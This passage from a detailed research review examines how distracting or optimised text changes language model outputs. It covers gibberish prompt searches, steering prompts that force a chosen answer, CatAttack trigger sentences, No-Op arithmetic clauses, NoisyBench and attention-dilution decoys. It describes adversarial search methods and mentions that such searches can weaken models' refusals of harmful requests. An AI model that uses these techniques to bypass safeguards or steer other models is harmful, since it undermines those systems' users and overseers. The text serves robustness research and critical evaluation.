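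In one near miss, the target text was a sentence calling *Moskva* the final album by the Russian pop group Glukoza, but Vicuna's output was a sentence calling it the final album by a different Russian band, Glintshake. The gibberish had conveyed the subject and the type of sentence but not the band's name.

Most of these prompts are fragile. Removing or replacing one token at random broke over 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that stripping punctuation could be a simple defence. Similar searches can also find strings that make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

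### What the tokens do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested whether such prompts need all their tokens. They searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, continue with a particular phrase, and ended up with 208. They could remove at least one token from 73% of these without changing the continuation. This is compatible with Cherepanova and Zou's result, because Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for tokens that could be removed, whereas Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random. The spare tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places.

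The last token mattered most. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, even when the rest of the string contained word pairs that never occurred in the training data. Some of the other tokens were fillers that dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, which tended to be close in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string that led to a phrase about the largest city in Arizona, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the continuation.

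*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* has a similar finding: that 2025 paper reports that the most influential tokens are mostly nouns and punctuation.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then repeated these experiments on ordinary text from Wikipedia. On average, they could delete 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, and what remained often read like a telegram. After this pruning, shuffling the remaining tokens was as damaging to ordinary prompts as to gibberish. The fragility of gibberish is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that models process it differently. Gibberish may be what remains of a normal prompt when a search selects for the parts that affect the next few words and not for grammar.

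### "Unnatural languages"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked whether gibberish could carry information that a model can use for something other than repeating a fixed sentence. They began with a normal sentence $S$, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search then replaced tokens one at a time to find the string $x$ from which two models could best recover the original:

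$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ is one of the two models, Mistral-7B or Vicuna-7B, and $t$ is an instruction, such as one to translate the string into natural language. A sentence about a rise in GoldMine Inc.'s stock price became a string with fragments like "nuier priceungeureau got sich last".

The researchers then gave various models these strings in place of the normal text and asked questions in plain English. One test used statements about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. The "shuffled" columns show the scores for the strings the search started from.

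| Model | Invented facts: normal | Shuffled | Unnatural | Arithmetic: normal | Shuffled | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
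| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

GPT-4o was not used in the search, but its score on invented facts still rose from 61% with the shuffled strings to 88% with the finished ones. The gain from the search is therefore not specific to Mistral and Vicuna.

The strings may be less strange than they look, because they still contain many of the original words. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and report significantly worse results when they excluded those words. The string for a problem about Carly's starfish includes "starfish", "seastar", "collected", "arms", 5, 7 and 14, and a patient person might work out a good deal from it. The test of invented facts is especially easy to pass, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the right keyword.

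Duan and colleagues also compared their unnatural strings with shortened versions of the arithmetic problems that kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens. Llama-3-70B scored 75% on the unnatural strings and 24% on the shortened problems. But in the one example they print, the shortened problem is missing the number 14 and can't be answered without it, so the comparison is partly a test of which method kept the numbers.

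They next trained models on unnatural instructions. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written responses, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced the shortened instructions with unnatural versions, leaving the responses in normal language. In head-to-head comparisons, a judge preferred the resulting models to ones trained on normal instructions 49.7% of the time on average, nearly a tie. The next table gives the models' scores on MixEval, a mixture of questions from standard tests.

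| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

The bottom row matters because a model can learn a lot about how to respond from the responses alone. Training with unnatural instructions beat training without any instructions by only two or three points for the two smaller models, but by almost 12 for Llama-3-70B. The larger gain is much better evidence that the strings carried usable information.

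Training on unnatural arithmetic problems also made models better at reading other unnatural problems. These models got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the normal versions and 11.9% for models trained on random tokens. So the strings share some regularities that a model can learn. However, unnatural problems were worse than normal ones for teaching arithmetic in general, perhaps because the problems were too long for the search to encode well.

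Two papers from 2026 also suggest that models can do without normal sentence structure if the text keeps the information. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models on systematically altered versions of English and found that the models learned the versions that preserved the full meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a dense notation, full of abbreviations and symbols, that people struggle to read but models can use to answer questions.

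### Irrelevant prompts in plain English

Readable text can also have effects that a reader wouldn't expect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. They had the model Qwen3.5-27B write 24 prompts about things like sealed chambers and night watchmen, each of which still asked for a direct answer. They filtered out any prompts that contained words related to the task. They then tested the rest on sample questions, had Qwen write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The search doesn't require access to a model's gradients because it uses only the model's answers.

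With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The best of seven standard prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, gave 60.1%, and an automatic method that wrote relevant prompts gave 68.0%. But OLMo-3-7B did about equally well with relevant and irrelevant optimised prompts, and the two smallest models did slightly better with a standard method.

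It is hard to tell how much the irrelevant content contributed, because the comparisons did not include a run without an added prompt. Qwen's 47% to 83% on school arithmetic with the standard methods looks low for a 2026 model of its size. Some of those methods may have led to answers that the scoring program couldn't find, whereas the spurious prompts all specified how the final line should look. Format can't explain everything, because a small model given only the formatting rule scored near chance on murder mysteries.

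Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that steered models towards particular answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one kind made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a plain order to pick the first answer. But these prompts were not really irrelevant, because the instructions for writing them suggested phrases like "the initial path is the only path". The filter checked for forbidden words rather than hints, and a model that picks option A after reading such a phrase has arguably understood it. The prompts mostly failed to steer Qwen towards goals that are harder to hint at. A direct order to give a prime number worked 65.7% of the time, while a spurious prompt worked 15.4% of the time.

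In a further test that supports this interpretation, Batorski and colleagues replaced most of each prompt with gibberish, leaving a little English about answering and format. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA was about the same with these prompts (55.2%) as with readable spurious prompts (54.4%), but its rate of choosing option A fell from 99.7% to 56.7%. The stories were evidently unnecessary for accuracy, but steering the model to option A depended much more on what the words meant.

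### Accidents or hidden patterns

Researchers disagree about why such strings exist. One view is that they are accidents of the model's geometry. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possible ten-token strings. Training constrains the model's behaviour on only a tiny fraction of these, and a search that follows the slope of the loss through the rest will find some that produce almost any likely output. On this view, a successful string is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

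The other view comes from research on images, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes exploit real patterns in the data. Suppose there are two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ assigns a number to each image $x$. The feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average, and *robustly useful* if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

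$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. People may be unable to see the ones that aren't robust.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that a classifier gave it a different label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, every image now looked mislabelled. They trained a fresh classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so relying on the features a person could see would lead to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on this version still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes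 must have contained patterns that also occur in normal images.

This doesn't rule out accidents. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built altered images that fooled one classifier but not others, and found that they were useless for training a new one. Accidents and real patterns evidently both exist, and checking whether an image also fools other models helps to tell them apart. The patterns may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers had given to such images, and did well above chance on most of them.

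Much of the evidence about text can be sorted in the same way. "Nobody" is clearly a real pattern, since it predicts contradiction throughout SNLI and fooled a model that the search had never used. Researchers have traced some other triggers to debris from web pages in the training data, which is a pattern too, if a less dignified one. Duan and colleagues' strings worked on GPT-4o and were useful for training. On the other side are AddAny's strings, which mostly failed on other models, and the spurious prompts, which transferred poorly. (Some of that failure may be trivial. A prompt found on medical multiple-choice questions cut OLMo's score on school arithmetic from 89.7% to 14.2%, possibly because it asked for a letter.)

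A real pattern can still be a shortcut, as the word "nobody" is. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on images from the same collections as the training data, so some of their hidden features could be shortcuts too.

The title of Duan and colleagues' paper borrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim that such things are features, but Duan and colleagues have weaker evidence for it. Ilyas and colleagues used images whose labels didn't match what a person could see in them, and training still worked. A comparable experiment for text would use strings with none of the original words. Duan and colleagues searched for such strings, but the ones they found worked much less well.

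## Irrelevant details in reasoning problems

Adding one ordinary but irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem can lead a model to the wrong answer. These problems are convenient tests because each has a single correct answer, and a reader can check which facts lead to it. Models also tend to write out their working, so the reader can often see which step used the irrelevant detail.

In GSM-IC, an early test of this kind from 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and found that language models solved fewer of them. They mainly wanted to know whether better prompts could help.

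### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used details that are harder to dismiss. They started with GSM8K, a standard collection of school problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. They turned 100 of these problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each one in 50 times. Then they added to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They call these clauses "No-Ops", after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

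In the best-known example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's total is 88, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama-3-8B both correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers saw similar mistakes in other problems. For instance, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the discount applied to.

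Every model tested did worse with the added clauses. Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, by over 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored significantly lower.

Better examples in the prompt helped surprisingly little. The prompts normally began with eight solved problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced these with eight solved versions of the test question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. A model could have copied the method and ignored the clause, but the stronger models' scores barely changed. Some models that were much worse at ordinary problems improved a great deal, and nobody has explained why. When the eight solved problems contained No-Op clauses of their own, Llama-3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

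Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. In those training problems, a number introduced by "but" usually needs to be subtracted. On this account, the kiwi error comes from a shortcut like the ones in the restaurant reviews, and the shortcut fails when the number is irrelevant to the question.

### Was the clause really irrelevant?

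However, people don't usually mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, so a reader might take the clause as a hint that the small ones don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun of the experiment on newer models, tested this idea. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the No-Op questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and kept 945 after discarding malformed ones. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of these clauses as truly irrelevant, and the rest as ambiguous or relevant.

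Some of the rejected clauses clearly changed the problem. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which changes his score. Others were only confusing, such as one that added the same item's price from the month before. One clause that passed described four of the boys in a problem as siblings of some of the girls.

On the unfiltered questions, the results matched the original study, in which GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two percentage points, and none of these losses was statistically significant.

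This is good evidence that the models responded to what a clause meant, since merely adding a sentence with a number in it didn't confuse them. But I would not go as far as the rerun's conclusion that the models' errors were reasonable.

The filter, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model. If it also tends to treat the kiwis' small size as relevant, it will label that clause ambiguous, and the filter will remove the questions that models tend to get wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, the second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. The losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, which reduces this concern, but with 117 questions a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

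The answer 185 is wrong because small kiwis still count toward the total. But a pupil who gave that answer might have understood every word and misjudged why the problem mentioned size. Jia and Liang's standard for a fair test would require testing the No-Op questions on people.

A separate criticism concerns the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found that a model's score varied between sets of 100 problems that differed only in their names and numbers, and took this as a sign of fragile reasoning. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out that some variation is inevitable. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $N$ problems, the number it solves has variance

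$$N\,p\,(1-p)$$

If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 2.2, so luck alone will produce scores from about 91 to 99. GPT-4o's scores ran from about 91 to 98. The templates may also have made the arithmetic harder. One problem originally had 62 toys in total, while its template allowed 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that template from 86.6% to 82.1%, even if it set up every sum correctly.

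Neither point explains the kiwi result. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the added clauses don't change the other numbers in the problem.

### Cat facts and DeepSeek R1

No-Op clauses have to fit the problem they appear in. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead looked for sentences that would cause errors in any maths problem, and tried them on reasoning models. They call the method CatAttack.

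GPT-4o first adds text before or after a problem. DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap model that doesn't reason at length, tries to solve the altered problem, and another model checks the answer. If the answer is right, GPT-4o revises the added text, up to 20 times. V3 could solve 1,618 of the 2,000 original problems, and GPT-4o found added text that made it fail on 574 of those. Of these 574 altered problems, 114 also led DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, to a wrong answer.

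Rajeev and colleagues then checked the successes by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same thing, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine successes from 1,618 problems. From these they took three sentences that don't refer to any particular problem and added each one to 225 new problems. The table uses figures from the first version of the paper (March 2025) to show how many times more often the models went wrong. It assumes that the numbered triggers in the results follow the order the paper introduces them.

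| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen-32B trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The paper's headline claim is an increase of more than 300% in wrong answers. This figure is based on the bottom row, where R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is an increase of 200%, or from about three failures to ten on 225 problems.

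The bottom row also counts a problem as failed if any one of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Random slips then add up, as they did for the human readers under AddSent. If R1 made errors at random on 1.5% of attempts, the share of problems with at least one error in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

which is almost exactly the reported 4.5%. The same sum for the Qwen model, with a baseline of 2.83%, gives about 8.3%, and Rajeev and colleagues report 8.0%.

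The sentences may still have had an effect. A model that fails a hard problem once will probably fail it again, so three attempts with harmless sentences would produce fewer failures than the formula predicts. The baseline is also unclear. Rajeev and colleagues mention six runs per prompt in one place and ten in another, and 1.5% could be either R1's average error rate or the share of problems it got wrong at least once. The comparison is fairer if it is the share of problems. The rows for single sentences avoid the problem of repeated chances, and they average about 1.6 times the baseline for R1, which would raise the error rate from 1.5% to 2.4%.

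The cat sentence seems to have had no effect on R1 and to have raised the Qwen model's error rate by a quarter. Yet Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that adding it to any maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. They print one example of an error with the sentence added, in which the answer to a coin-tossing problem changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32.

The sentence that affected R1 most isn't really irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. R1 correctly found that a side of a certain triangle was 61 units long. With the question about 175 added, it produced seven times as many tokens, ran into contradictions, and settled on 175 on the grounds that the problem had suggested it. R1 had evidently understood the suggestion and given it too much weight. (The paper's other example for this sentence runs backwards. It asks for Bob's weight, which works out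 to 160 pounds, and lists 160 as the answer after the sentence was added and 171.43 as the answer before.)

Longer responses take more computation even when the answer is right. When a sentence was added to the problem, 28% of R1's responses and 26.4% of OpenAI o1's were more than 1.5 times as long as the response to the original problem. But the length of reasoning models' responses varies a good deal between attempts, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a second attempt at the unaltered problem was that long.

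Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. About a week later, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, an account from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, described a larger test with 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models. Some models became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer, but this figure is hard to interpret because the account doesn't include the baseline error rates. An increase from one error in 1,000 to eight, for example, would be a 700% increase. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Further training made some models more robust to the sentences in the training data, but new sentences still caused failures.

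### NoisyBench and its averages

Irrelevant text now reaches models more often as whole documents or old conversations than as a stray sentence. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets that cover reasoning, answering from documents, using tools, and what they call alignment, including social bias. Each question appears in four settings: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative that a language model wrote for that question. Each setting has 2,766 examples.

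The size of the drop depends on how one averages the 11 scores. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the scores. Low scores dominate it. A model that scores 80 on two tests has a harmonic mean of 80, but if one score falls to 10, the harmonic mean falls to about 18, while the ordinary mean falls only to 45. The table shows both averages, with the ordinary means calculated from the individual scores that Lee and colleagues report.

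| Model | Average | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Harmonic | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| | Ordinary | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Harmonic | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| | Ordinary | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmonic | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |
| | Ordinary | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

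In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The 80% drop occurred in the model at the bottom of the table, which has only 8 billion parameters. Its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the drop in its harmonic mean. Its ordinary mean fell by 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard negatives lowered the harmonic mean by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%, still a large loss for a strong model.

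Gemini's losses varied widely between tests. On two tests that require answers from documents, hard negatives cut its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one and from 87.3 to 37.4 on the other. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, a difference of one or two problems. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same competition fell much further, from 76.0 to 41.4.

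Some of the drop in performance on the document tests may come from false information rather than distraction. Lee and colleagues removed any distractor that might help a model, but their filter could have missed passages that contain false claims, because those don't help.

The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misaligned. It cites scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, where Gemini fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. But the paper's table shows that both lower scores are for hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1 87.0. Two other tests, of a model's self-awareness and its survival instinct, support the claim better. An unrelated chat history lowered Gemini's score from 97.9 to 76.3 on the first and from 84.4 to 53.7 on the second.

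Tools such as search and a calculator raised the models' scores on clean questions but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model working in several steps can carry an error from one step to the next, or search again using terms from the distractor.

All the models in NoisyBench date from 2025, and the newest in the No-Op rerun is Claude Opus 4.6, so these results can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 ignore irrelevant details.

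### Whether longer reasoning helps

Writing out more steps might give a model more chances to notice that a detail doesn't matter. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) provide some evidence on this in *†DAGGER*, using arithmetic problems in Bangla. They objected that the sentences added in earlier tests such as GSM-IC often had nothing to do with the rest of the problem, so a model could filter them out without following the problem. Their distractors involve people and things already in the problem. Some give a quantity that belongs to somebody else, some give another property of the same objects, and some describe an event that had no effect, such as a cancelled purchase. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the distractors didn't change the right answer, which makes this a fairer test than the No-Op questions.

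The altered problems contain 2.7 distractors on average. The table shows accuracy without and with them on two sets of problems, MGSM and MSVAMP.

| Model and method | MGSM | MSVAMP | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary steps | 38.4% / 13.7% | 53.7% / 13.0% | 636 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary steps | 76.8% / 54.3% | 72.3% / 48.7% | 599 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning model | 88.0% / 70.5% | 81.1% / 66.9% | 3,128 |
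| Gemma 3 12B, graph, no extra training | 60.4% / 47.7% | 74.2% / 61.1% | 316 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, after training | 78.4% / 64.0% | 78.8% / 66.8% | 359 |

The two reasoning models, Qwen 3 8B and 4B, lost between 14 and 20 points, less than most of the others, but they wrote about five times as much as Gemma 3 12B. Both wrote more when distractors were present. On MGSM, the 8B model's average output rose from 2,074 tokens to 3,662, and the distractors still led it to many wrong answers.

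The comparison can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the reasoning models were also trained differently. Responses were limited to 7,168 tokens, and if the distractors pushed some of them past that limit, it caused part of the loss.

Lee and colleagues report a more discouraging result on NoisyBench, where accuracy fell as the models spent more tokens on reasoning. This result also needs careful interpretation, because difficult questions tend to produce both long responses and wrong answers, with or without a distractor. The best test would vary how long the same model may reason about the same question. Still, o1-mini subtracted the kiwis in one of its reasoning steps, and neither study gives much reason to think that extra steps alone protect a model.

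As an alternative, Al Nazi and colleagues make the model mark which numbers matter by writing a graph instead of prose. Each quantity is a node labelled as a distractor or not, and each operation lists the nodes it uses. For Oliver's kiwis, the graph would have nodes for 44, 58 and 2 × 44, a sum that uses all three, and a distractor node for the five small kiwis. An ordinary program then works backwards from the final node and calculates only the values that node depends on.

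With this format, distractors lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 12.7 and 13.1 points before any extra training, compared with 22.5 and 23.6 points when it wrote ordinary steps. Training on about 6,000 problems raised its accuracy considerably but left the losses about the same, at 14.4 and 12.0 points. For this model, the greater robustness seems to come from the format and the higher accuracy from the training. The smaller Gemma 3 4B benefited less and still lost 23.4 and 27.4 points after training. The trained 12B model came close to Qwen 3 8B's overall accuracy with 89% fewer tokens.

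### Rewards for finding the evidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for its final answer. A model that guesses correctly after reading the wrong passage gets the same reward as one that found the right passage, so the reward does little to discourage such guessing. Lee and colleagues add a second reward, called RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward), when the model's reasoning identifies the helpful information among the distractors. Their training questions come with distractors, useful hints, both, or neither.

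The table shows harmonic means on NoisyBench for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Training on model answers | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

With random documents, RARE improved on the unchanged model by 25%, not the 55% that Lee and colleagues report. They print its average score as 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6. Most of RARE's advantage here over simply rewarding correct answers in the presence of distractors comes from one reasoning test, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Had that score stayed at 15.9, the average would have been about 39.4. With chat histories and hard negatives, the simpler reward produced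 much of the gain, and RARE added only about two points in each case.

Training directly on example answers made the model much worse in every column. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had.

### A model that distracts itself

A model can learn to recognise a fixed set of distractors, a weakness that Jia and Liang discovered. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes new distractors as it improves. The same model acts as both an adversary that writes misleading hints and a reasoner that solves problems.

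For each problem $q$, the reasoner first makes several attempts without a hint, which gives a success rate $p(q)$. The adversary then writes a hint $h$, and the reasoner tries again with the hint in its input, for a success rate of $p(q,h)$. The adversary's reward is the difference:

$$r = p(q) - p(q,h)$$

Suppose the reasoner succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it. The adversary's reward is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. If the reasoner had succeeded only once in eight attempts without the hint, the reward could not exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for hints that make the reasoner fail problems it can normally solve. The reasoner gets rewards for correct answers both with and without hints, so each role makes the other's task harder.

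Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points on seven sets of mathematics problems, for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Hints from the 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly four to five points. This loss is modest, but it means a small model can write hints that distract much stronger models it never trained against.

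These hints are closer to bad advice than to irrelevant context, because the adversary is instructed to steer the reasoner towards a wrong approach. The reasoner must check an argument to resist them, but it can ignore a fact about cats just by recognising that the fact is irrelevant. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the benefits extended to other kinds of altered context.

The method also assumes that a hint never changes the correct answer. If the adversary wrote a hint like the remark about the two-pointers, training would reward the reasoner for ignoring a relevant fact. Enough such training could make a model overstable.

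## How irrelevant words reach the answer inside the model

Training can make a model better at ignoring distractors without revealing how they changed its answers. To learn how, researchers trace the effect of the added words from layer to layer in models whose weights are public. Attention is the natural place to start, because the word "Computers" can affect what the model predicts after "The capital of Germany is" only if an attention head carries information from that word to later positions.

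### How a head divides its attention

A head scores each available position $j$ by how well its key vector $k_j$ matches the current query vector $q$, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention:

$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector.

Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and fifty filler tokens score 2 each. Since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the relevant token gets $2{,}981/(2{,}981 + 50 \times 7.4)$, or about 89% of the attention. Now suppose some of the fillers are replaced with decoys, tokens similar enough to the relevant one to score 7.5.

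| Competing tokens | Relevant token | Decoys, total | Fillers, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fillers | 89% | none | 11% |
| 49 fillers, 1 decoy | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 48 fillers, 2 decoys | 43% | 52% | 5% |

The relevant token's own score is 8 in every row. One decoy with a score of 7.5 takes as much attention as 245 fillers with a score of 2, because $e^{7.5-2} \approx 245$. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) proves more generally that if many distractors score close to the useful tokens, the useful tokens must lose most of their share of attention. It recommends deleting distractors from the model's stored keys and values so that they no longer take attention from the useful tokens.

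The shares always add up to one, so when no token is relevant, a head's attention still has to go somewhere. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes how models learn to use the first few tokens of a text as "attention sinks", which absorb the excess. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures on very long inputs to attention spreading over more and more documents, and studies adding a learned constant to the formula's denominator. With a constant of $e^8$ and no relevant token, the fifty fillers would get 11% of the attention between them instead of 100%.

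### One decoy among fifty sentences

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They hid a sentence giving a secret code among fifty other sentences and asked the model for the code. The decoys had the same wording as the true sentence but gave a different number. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows how a model would do if it picked one of the codes at random.

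| Decoys among the fifty sentences | Gemma's accuracy | Random choice among the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The whole curve, which falls from 1.00 to 0.67 to 0.33, is about what guessing would produce. If two sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the text shows which code is right, so a human reader could only guess too. By Jia and Liang's standard, these examples aren't valid. The fall also looks a lot like the arithmetic above, where the relevant token's share fell from 89% to 58% to 43%, but each point on the curve comes from only 15 trials, so a single answer moves it by 0.067.

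A second experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues avoids this problem. Each prompt contained 300 records, and the question named the character it was about, such as Stannis Baratheon, whose castle is Dragonstone. When the other records were about unrelated objects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right every time. When all 300 records had the same form ("X's castle is Y"), Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Claude's figure comes from only 36 answers, and over a third of the calls to it failed for technical reasons. Decoys therefore lower accuracy even when the question has an answer, though far less than the results with secret codes suggest. In both of GPT-4.1's errors, the model cited the correct record but gave the wrong castle, so the errors didn't come from failing to find the record.

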